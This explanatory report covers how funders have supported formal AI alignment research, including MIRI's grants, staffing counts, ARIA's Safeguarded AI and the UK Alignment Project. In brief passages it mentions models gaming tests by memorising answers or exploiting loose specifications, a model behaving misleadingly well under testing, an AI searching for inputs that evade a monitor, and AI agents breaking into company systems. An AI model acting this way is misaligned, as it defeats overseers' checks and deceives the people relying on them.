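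Another reason was diversity, since MIRI was unusually pessimistic about standard approaches to safety and the funder wanted some researchers to concentrate on how those approaches could fail. The value of a different approach depends on how likely it is to succeed where the others fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that mainstream research has a 50% chance of making AI safe, and that another $500,000 would raise this to 50.2%. If the same money gave an unusual approach a 1% chance of working where the mainstream fails, the overall chance would be 50% + 50% × 1% = 50.5%, so the unusual approach would be the better choice. If it gave only a 0.1% chance, the overall chance would be 50.05%, and mainstream research would be the better choice.

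The argument from diversity supports a small grant better than a large one, because the first few people on a neglected approach add more variety than the next few. It also needs a limit, since it could justify funding almost any unpopular idea. In its 2016 case for "hits-based giving", Open Philanthropy wrote that it would support work more than 90% likely to fail if the expected value was high enough. But it warned that a funder with only a superficial understanding of neglected projects might choose those that others had rejected for good reasons. To avoid this, it aimed to understand each field deeply or rely on someone who did. In MIRI's case, Open Philanthropy had tried hard to understand the research and remained unconvinced, so it was relying heavily on the possibility that its own judgment was wrong.

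### Dewey's 10%

In a 2017 essay, Dewey gave his own view of the research, which he called "highly reliable agent design". He understood the case for it to be that people may be unable to correct a very capable system, so its designers need to understand reasoning at a fundamental level before they build it.

Dewey accepted much of this, including that existing theories of ideal reasoning were inadequate. He mainly doubted that a better theory would apply to the first advanced AI systems, and put the chance that it would at roughly 25%. He knew of no case where anyone had used a complete axiomatic description of an AI system to predict, explain or fix a problem in it, or to design a system that avoided one. Solomonoff induction, for example, had been around for decades without such a success. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers had told him that AIXI, a related theory of an ideal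 agent, was a useful source of inspiration, but he considered this a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI promised.

He was also troubled that so few AI researchers supported the work. MIRI's ideas about corrigibility and about specifying human values had attracted respected researchers, so prejudice against MIRI could not fully explain the lack of interest in its theory of reasoning. But he thought specialists could overlook good work from outside their field, because few professional philosophers had taken up MIRI's decision theory, which he considered a real advance in philosophy. Given both concerns, he estimated about a 20% chance that a mature version of the research would significantly help people build aligned AI if little other alignment research were done.

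But other alignment research was likely to be done, and Dewey thought some of it looked better. He favoured training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, which suited existing methods and did not require researchers to solve every problem of reasoning in advance. These alternatives lowered his estimate to about 10%, which still assumes that the theory matures in time. If the chance of that were 30%, a number invented for illustration, the overall chance of significant help would be 3%.

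Soares replied that MIRI was worried about early design choices that seem small but are hard to undo. In the early 1970s, the designers of the programming language C marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and the resulting errors still cause security problems. He also pointed to probability theory, which helps engineers understand learning methods, and hoped that a theory of logical uncertainty would be similarly useful. Probability theory is a better precedent than AIXI, but it does not fully answer Dewey, because it does not try to describe a whole AI system.

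Dewey still wanted someone to fund the work. Other funders were unlikely to support it, and he wanted enough research to continue for people to find out whether he was wrong. He thought MIRI was already about the right size for this, and was ambivalent about paying for it to grow.

### One enthusiastic review

Later in 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended giving MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. It gave two main reasons. First, it had made more grants in AI safety, so a larger one to MIRI would no longer look like a special endorsement. Second, it had received a very positive review of logical induction from a machine-learning researcher interested in AI safety, whom others in the field regarded as outstanding. It had previously found nobody similarly qualified who was as excited about MIRI's research.

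The funder said that most of its advisers' opinions and arguments still left it sceptical, but it was now more confident that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), the money would cover half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend, provided MIRI could raise the other half elsewhere.

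The review was good evidence of technical quality, which the funder had found hard to judge. It may also have been evidence of usefulness, since the reviewer cared about AI safety and might have seen applications the advisers had missed. But the funder did not name the reviewer or describe the argument, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the enthusiasm was for the mathematics and how much for its applications.

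The difference affects how large the grant should be. Suppose the funder initially gave the research a 5% chance of proving extremely valuable. If an enthusiastic review is twice as likely for such research as for other research, the chance rises to 9.5%, enough to justify a considerably larger grant. If the reviewer mainly admired the proofs, the review might be only 1.2 times as likely for such research, and the chance would rise to 5.9%.

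It also matters how many people the funder asked. If ten outstanding researchers read an elegant but useless result, and each had a 10% chance of loving it, there would be a 65% chance that at least one of them did. One favourable review is therefore weaker evidence if the funder asked many people, and the funder did not say how many it had approached. It did say that it would not generally make a comparable grant because of such a review alone. MIRI's early work on alignment and the values it shared with the funder made the review count for more.

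### The later and larger grants

MIRI received most of the money after 2017, when the funder published much less of its reasoning.

| Year | Amount | Period | Main stated basis for the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | Signal of qualified support |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | New review, less concern about endorsement |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | Committee's average |
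| 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | Committee's average |

For the 2020 grant, Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the basic advantages and disadvantages much as before. Yet MIRI (2020) calculated that this grant and the rest of the 2019 one came to $4.38 million a year, nearly nine times the 2016 amount. That was about 60% of its expected budget, although the funder had said in 2017 that it usually avoided providing more than half. (Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2020) gives a lower figure, $6.24 million, because the foundation provided only part of the grant.)

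A committee of staff and trusted outside advisers had set the 2019 and 2020 amounts. Each member proposed how to divide a fixed budget among several organisations, and the funder averaged the proposals. Averaging lets one enthusiastic member raise a grant substantially. If five members proposed $0, $1 million, $1 million, $2 million and $16 million, the grant would be $4 million, although four of them wanted to give $2 million or less. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* says the funder chose averaging to leave room for individual judgement. It also says that the funder was not vetting these organisations as thoroughly as it would have liked, and that other donors sometimes overestimated how deeply it had investigated them. The funder disbanded the committee in 2022, around the time that MIRI's main focus shifted away from technical research, according to MIRI (2025).

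### What moved the money

In 2017, praise for a theorem helped to multiply MIRI's annual support, even though most of the funder's advisers still doubted that the research would be useful. This is some evidence that mathematics attracts undeserved funding. The 2016 decision fits that view less well, because the reviewers were mostly unimpressed by the mathematics and the funder gave money for other reasons. One of its advisers also rated the most technically impressive paper as unpromising for safety.

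Diversity and the small chance of a great success explain the first grant well, and could explain the second if the review made success seem more likely. They do not explain why support grew so much by 2020, since the funder reported no new technical result and no change in its basic view. MIRI's plans to expand and the committee's trust in its staff are more likely explanations. In its 2016 essay on hits-based giving, the funder acknowledged that its staff had many social ties in the effective altruism community, which it considered MIRI part of, and that such ties can make it hard to judge a grant objectively. The later grants are also poor evidence about theorems because they were for general support, and in 2018 MIRI had begun to keep much of its newer research private.

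The record gives the causal claim only limited support. Admiration for the technical work probably contributed to one increase, but reputation, personal trust and a willingness to fund long shots seem to have mattered more. An informal research group with the same history and connections might have received similar support, but we have no such group for comparison.

The funder's published standards have since become stricter. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* still endorses risky projects, but says the funder tries to support only those with "clear goals and legible outputs" and turns down projects if it is unsure what success would look like. Agent foundations would have had trouble meeting that standard in 2016, when reviewers could not agree on the purpose of its results.

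### The forecast about deep learning

The advisers' forecast has held up well so far. Ten years later, the most capable AI systems use deep learning, and no developer is known to have used MIRI's theory of ideal reasoning to make one safer. Half of the forecast's 20 years remain, but the theory would have to become useful for systems very unlike the ones MIRI's researchers had in mind.

Soares agreed with the advisers that people would probably lack a principled understanding of how the first smarter-than-human systems reason. Unlike them, he thought this would make such systems much harder to align. He also thought basic research had a better chance than they did of changing which kind of AI came first. That hope has failed, since developers kept to deep learning. Deep learning's success does not refute his point about alignment, because a method can produce very capable systems that nobody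 knows how to align.

Dewey's preferred alternative has done better. Developers widely adopted RLHF, which partly resembles what he described, although it usually rewards a model's answers more than its reasoning. He also expected that failures in earlier systems would probably reveal any gaps in researchers' fundamental understanding before the stakes became too high. Some informative failures have appeared, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5's misleadingly good behaviour in tests, which researchers explained without a theory of ideal reasoning. But Dewey accepted that some failures might not appear until systems were far more capable.

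## Where grants and jobs go

Formal alignment work supports few dedicated jobs, although the British government has recently paid for a good deal of it.

### How many people have jobs in formal work

A count from September 2025 found 620 full-time equivalents at 68 active organisations doing technical AI safety research, about twice its author's 2022 estimate. The share doing formal work depends on which groups count as formal.

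| Groups counted as formal | FTE | Share of 620 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations: Dovetail Research (5), CORAL (2), Orthogonal (1) | 8 | 1.3% |
| The same, plus the Alignment Research Center (4) and ARIA (1) | 13 | 2.1% |
| The same, plus Timaeus (8) and Simplex (2) | 23 | 3.7% |

Altair runs Dovetail, and Kosoy leads CORAL. Under interpretability, the count includes Timaeus, which works on singular learning theory, and Simplex, which uses mathematics from physics to study how models represent beliefs. Both also run experiments, so 3.7% is a generous figure for these organisations. The other interpretability groups have 112 FTE, nearly five times the total for all the formal groups.

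The count puts each organisation under a single heading, which hides theorists who work inside large companies. For example, it lists all 30 of Google DeepMind's full-time-equivalent staff under miscellaneous research, although Arb Research names Jonah Brown-Cohen, who co-wrote the theorems on prover-estimator debate, among the company's staff. The count's author estimated most staff numbers from organisations' websites and listed one organisation twice. An academic who works on technical safety objected that many people do such research at places that don't call themselves safety organisations. If so, the count leaves out both mathematicians and experimenters, and nobody knows which of the two missing groups is larger.

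Adding company staff makes the formal share smaller. Arb's estimate of more than 500 FTE adjusting models at AI companies would bring the total to at least 1,120, of which the 23 are about 2%. Another set of estimates allows for a higher theory headcount. Staffing ranges for eight theory programmes active in 2025 total 14 to 73 FTE, with no figure for agent foundations. But the same person can appear under several programmes, as *Methodology* explains, so the upper end is probably too high.

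The narrow figure, 1.3% of the jobs in the count, is still a useful baseline. Agent foundations had 1.2% of the safety papers accepted at the three leading machine-learning conferences, about what its staffing would predict. Its share of jobs has probably fallen, as its share of papers has. Among the organisations in the count that already existed in 2020, agent foundations groups have 12 of 154 FTE, or about 8%. This is only a rough guide to 2020, because the count uses the same staff figure for an organisation in every year.

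### What became of MIRI's team

Most of that 8% was MIRI, listed in the count at 10 FTE before its technical research ended. In mid-2024 MIRI announced that Scott Garrabrant and the rest of its agent foundations team would leave at the end of June and continue as independent researchers. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky had set up the team and sponsored it within the organisation. As AI capabilities advanced, both grew more pessimistic that such research would produce significant results in time.

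MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a different focus, or hosting it as an independent group with its own restricted funds, before deciding to part ways. They praised the team's work and did not say the mathematics had been a mistake. (MIRI did say in 2020 that a research push had largely failed, but that was a separate programme begun in 2017.) They based the decision on expected payoff, because even a theory that would succeed in 20 years has little value to someone who expects dangerous AI in five.

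MIRI's decision to close the team is strong evidence against the idea that prestige alone keeps formal researchers employed. Soares and Yudkowsky had spent years defending the research and had more reason than almost anyone to keep funding it. An outside funder had also once multiplied its support partly because of one of the team's theorems.

Some former members have continued their research. Arb Research names Sam Eisenstat among the people working on natural abstractions in 2025, and Abram Demski was still studying how an agent could modify itself without changing its goals. The job count covers only organisations, so it leaves out people who work alone. If all ten FTE had continued full-time and been counted, agent foundations would have had 18 of 630 FTE, or 2.9%, more than double its share in the job count.

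### Training places and vacancies

Training programmes now produce far more researchers than formal groups could hire. By one estimate from spring 2026, 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete AI safety research fellowships that year. Many of the programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. If only one fellow in a hundred wanted a career in formal work, those 20 to 25 people would be about as many as the formal groups employ under the widest definition.

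Several programmes help people enter theoretical alignment research. MATS, one of the best-known, pairs newcomers with established researchers and has included agent foundations among its subjects. PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, brings in physicists and neuroscientists, and Iliad organises conferences and courses on mathematical approaches to alignment. There seems to be no published breakdown of places by type of research, so it is unclear whether formal work has a larger share of trainees than of jobs. A useful count would also follow trainees for a few years to see what kind of research they end up doing. MATS reports that 80% of its earlier alumni went on to work in AI safety, but that figure would include anyone who came to do theory and moved to empirical safety work.

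Hiring managers say they are short of senior people and therefore look for juniors who need little supervision. This is an obstacle for all newcomers, and probably a greater one in theoretical work, where there are very few potential mentors.

In one analysis of the job board run by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, nearly half the vacancies at AI companies asked for expertise in information security. So if mathematics attracts recruits, it does not seem to attract the employers with the most jobs. Machine-checked proofs, one kind of formal work, may be an exception because they can make software harder to attack. A British government agency has moved its funding toward this work.

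### ARIA's change of plan

ARIA, the British research funding agency, has committed £59 million to a programme called Safeguarded AI. The programme began as an attempt to carry out the proposal for guaranteed safe AI, and its first director, David Dalrymple, was the proposal's lead author.

Under the original plan, theorists would develop mathematical languages for describing the world and for stating what counts as safe, and programmers would turn those languages into tools. A nonprofit would then receive £18 million to develop AI that could use the tools, and other teams would apply the result to problems such as running energy networks and clinical trials. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, up to five teams received funding to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals for the £18 million.

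ARIA cancelled that award in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the latest four or five leading models had each been more capable than he expected. He now thought general-purpose models would soon have many of the abilities the award was meant to produce. He had told colleagues that ARIA would more likely than not reject every applicant, and the agency's chief technology officer suggested stopping at once.

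ARIA then dropped a planned call for applications in areas such as energy. It had hoped to show that companies could offer powerful AI through a safer channel than a general-purpose chatbot. That would have reduced the danger only if the most hazardous models were not openly available, and ARIA concluded that this condition had not been met.

Nora Ammann, who also founded Principles of Intelligence, now leads the programme. It concentrates on tools for machine-checked proof and their use in cybersecurity. Teams build security-critical software in eight-week cycles and prove its main properties under stated assumptions about the attacker. A separate team then tries to break the software. Dalrymple's leading example was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly send signals over the internet instead of dedicated wires.

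He also thought the tools could help train AI models. A model that earns a reward for passing tests can learn to pass those tests without solving the problem. A proof checker is harder to fool this way, because the proof must cover every case allowed by the specification. For example, a sorting program could pass 100 tests by storing the 100 answers, but no valid proof would show that it sorts every list. The model could still exploit a badly written specification. If the specification requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

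ARIA's new plan makes a practical success more likely. Verifying a firewall does not require a world model for a general-purpose AI system, and the attacking team can expose a bad assumption within weeks. Dalrymple listed quicker feedback among the reasons for the choice, along with the expectation that AI would soon change society. But while a verified firewall protects a power grid from human or AI attackers, it does not make any AI system do what its developers intend. ARIA is still funding formal work, but less of that work is alignment research in the sense under dispute.

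The headcount relies on a list of safety organisations and gives ARIA only one FTE, so the true share of people paid to do formal work could be several times higher. If ARIA's £59 million lasts four years and a pound is worth $1.35, the programme spends about $20 million a year, enough for 100 people at $200,000 each. Adding them to both the formal count of 23 and the total of 620 would raise the formal share from 3.7% to 17%. The 17% is an upper limit, because some of the money goes to interface designers, social scientists and people who attack software, and many of the mathematicians would not describe their subject as alignment.

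### The Alignment Project

Another British programme, the Alignment Project, is explicitly about alignment. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, launched it in July 2025 with just over £15 million. By February 2026 the fund had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, several foundations and ARIA.

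When The Alignment Project published its research agenda, it said it had deliberately chosen areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. The agenda consists of questions for particular disciplines, ordered roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, according to UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*. The section on complexity theory argues that high confidence in alignment will require formal guarantees as well as observation. It also expresses the hope that a well-chosen definition could do for AI security what entropy did for information theory. *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, a short forum post, called the agenda "surprisingly theoretical / broad".

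UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. About one in 13 won funding. Staff shortlisted 101 and worked with those applicants on their plans and budgets, then expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* states that grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. The average was about £450,000 if the whole fund went to the 60 winners.

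Public descriptions of six of the projects show how varied they are. Here a project counts as formal if its main planned product is a definition, model or theorem, and as empirical if that product is a measurement or a trained system. It counts as mixed if the researchers plan both to develop a mathematical method and to test it on real models. Three of the descriptions come from UK AISI, two from Stanford University's *MSE faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, and one from the ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen.

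| Project | Main planned product | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism and information design (Bergemann, Morris and colleagues) | Economic models of rules and incentives for AI | Formal |
| A Mathematical Model of Misalignment (Van Roy) | General model of how training could produce a dangerous system | Formal |
| Precision optimisation (Silverstein and Ganguli) | Training method with predictable results, tested at scale | Mixed |
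| Scientist AI (LawZero) | AI system whose reasoning people can inspect | Empirical |
| Test awareness (Abdelnabi, Andriushchenko and Geiping) | Measurements of whether models know they are being tested | Empirical |
| (Mis)aligned Preferences (Duchi, Van Roy and Johari) | Account of the data needed to capture honest preferences | Unclear |

Two of the six projects are clearly formal, but the six are not a reliable guide to the other 54. UK AISI picked three of them to illustrate the range of the portfolio, and the other three are included because their universities publicised them. Even if the six were a random sample, the true share of formal projects could be anywhere from about 4% to 78%. Classifying all 60 by the same rule and weighting each by the size of its grant would show how much of the funding goes to formal work.

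The training method in the third row is a good example of mixed work, because the project will test a prediction from its own theory. Many settings can fit the same data, and developers cannot easily predict which of them an ordinary training method will find. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on a method whose results should follow a known probability distribution. If it works on large models, developers might be able to steer training away from simple but misaligned solutions.

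One grant for a formal project went to researchers who had already attracted a lot of attention. Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, with Andrew Koh, wrote a 2026 paper on how to govern an agent whose abilities and aims are not fully observable. *What Transactive Energy Already Knows* reports that the paper went viral on social media, which is rare for mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to design rules for people with private information. The case fits the claim that mathematics attracts attention, but it has other explanations. Bergemann and Morris are eminent economists, and their subject was topical after AI agents had broken into Hugging Face and part of OpenAI's own systems.

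The Alignment Project has not become a steady source of income for theorists. The government announced in February 2026 that a second round would open that summer, but UK AISI now considers a similar programme unlikely in 2026. It still expects to offer other academic grants. The ELLIS Institute's grant lasts two years, so a theorist who left another field for a grant of that length would soon need a different funder.

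### Philanthropic and company money

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Its published grants in the field came to about $400 million in 2025, more than twice the total from the other main funders. Much of that money went to policy and to training people. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, which advertises places for trainee grantmakers, the funder's technical safety team made more than $150 million in grants that year. Coefficient Giving has published no figure for theory.

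Its earlier calls for proposals favoured experiments. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) lists grants worth $16.6 million. Applicants had to work with deep learning, which ruled out most research on ideal agents but not mathematics about neural networks. Ganguli received one of the grants, for interpretability, so the two funders' preferences partly overlap.

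Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. The estimate probably covers a narrower category than the $150 million, and may exclude interpretability and tests of dangerous abilities, for example. The two figures therefore don't show that Open Philanthropy's technical grants grew more than twelvefold in a year.

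The team's staff may matter as much as its written priorities. MATS describes two programme officers, one who had done research on robustness and interpretability and one who had worked at the testing organisation Apollo Research. They will understand experimental proposals better than complicated proofs. Staff also gather outside experts' opinions before writing a call for proposals, so if most of those experts run experiments, the next call will probably be for experiments too. Critics blamed a similar mechanism for string theory's dominance.

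Coefficient Giving still funds some theory. It has supported Kosoy's programme of about three people, as have ARIA, UK AISI and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Because all four support the same small group, counting funders overstates how much money there is for theory.

Other calls are mostly about problems with current or near-future models. In its *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*, Schmidt Sciences asked for research on understanding, predicting and controlling risks from the most advanced systems, with grants that could exceed $5 million. It did not specify a method, so a theorist could apply. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes over $5 million in grants to 11 recipients for work on biosecurity, cybersecurity, synthetic content and tests of AI agents. Those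 topics leave little room for a general theory of agents.

Philanthropic budgets for AI safety are growing quickly. One forecast for 2026 put giving at $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, $350 million from Longview Philanthropy and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing to the field in 2025. If theory's share stayed the same, its funding would more than double. The forecast does not divide the money by type of research, and much of the increase may go to policy or to protecting society from the misuse of AI.

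### Whether governments favour formal work

Comparing annual spending requires several guesses. The table spreads ARIA's money evenly over four years and the Alignment Project's over two, at $1.35 to the pound. It counts all of ARIA's programme as formal, and a third of the Alignment Project, in line with the six known grants. For Coefficient Giving it counts 4% of spending as formal, which is roughly the formal share of jobs under the widest definition.

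| Programme | Spending per year | Assumed formal share | Formal work per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | $20 million | 100% | $20 million |
| Alignment Project | $18 million | 33% | $6 million |
| Coefficient Giving's technical team | $150 million | 4% | $6 million |

On these assumptions, the two British programmes spend $26 million of their $38 million on formal work, or 68%. Coefficient Giving would match that sum if it devoted 17% of its technical grants to formal work. If verified security software does not count as alignment research, most of ARIA's contribution is excluded, and the Alignment Project would spend about as much on formal work as Coefficient Giving, from a budget about an eighth the size.

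British grants therefore seem to favour formal work more than the largest philanthropist's do, though both estimated shares could be badly wrong. British government jobs do not favour formal work. The count of safety staff lists 50 technical FTE at UK AISI, all under model evaluations, which is more than twice the total for all formal groups combined. The government uses its own staff to test models and pays outsiders to work on theory. Two programmes in one country are a poor guide to governments in general.

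UK AISI's advisers give a practical reason for wanting proofs. Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist quoted by UK AISI, argues that provable guarantees suit safety measures that have to withstand optimisation. If a monitor fails on one input in a billion, random tests will probably miss the failure, but an attacker, or a capable AI system that gains from evading the monitor, may search for that input. A proof could rule out such failures in advance, if its assumptions hold. Shafi Goldwasser, another adviser, makes a similar argument based on the threat of adversarial attacks. Her background is in cryptography, where this reasoning has worked well, partly because cryptographers can define exactly what a secure code must do.

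Division of labour may also explain the difference. AI companies have the private models, the computing power and a commercial reason to run experiments, so a public funder adds less by paying for more experiments. University mathematicians can work on theory without any of these. OpenAI's Mia Glaese, explaining the company's contribution to the Alignment Project, said the project complements OpenAI's internal research and that independent teams should test different assumptions. So a company can employ mostly experimenters and still give money to a fund with a theoretical agenda.

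The simplest explanation for where the money goes may be the people in charge. Dalrymple designed ARIA's programme around his own proposal, and ARIA gives its directors unusual freedom. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, co-invented debate and helped prove theorems about it. Their choices may reflect good judgement about what others neglect, a personal taste for mathematics, or both. ARIA's cancelled award shows that Dalrymple, though an enthusiast for formal methods, was willing to change course when the facts changed. But he gave up the machine-learning development, while the funding for mathematical tools continued.
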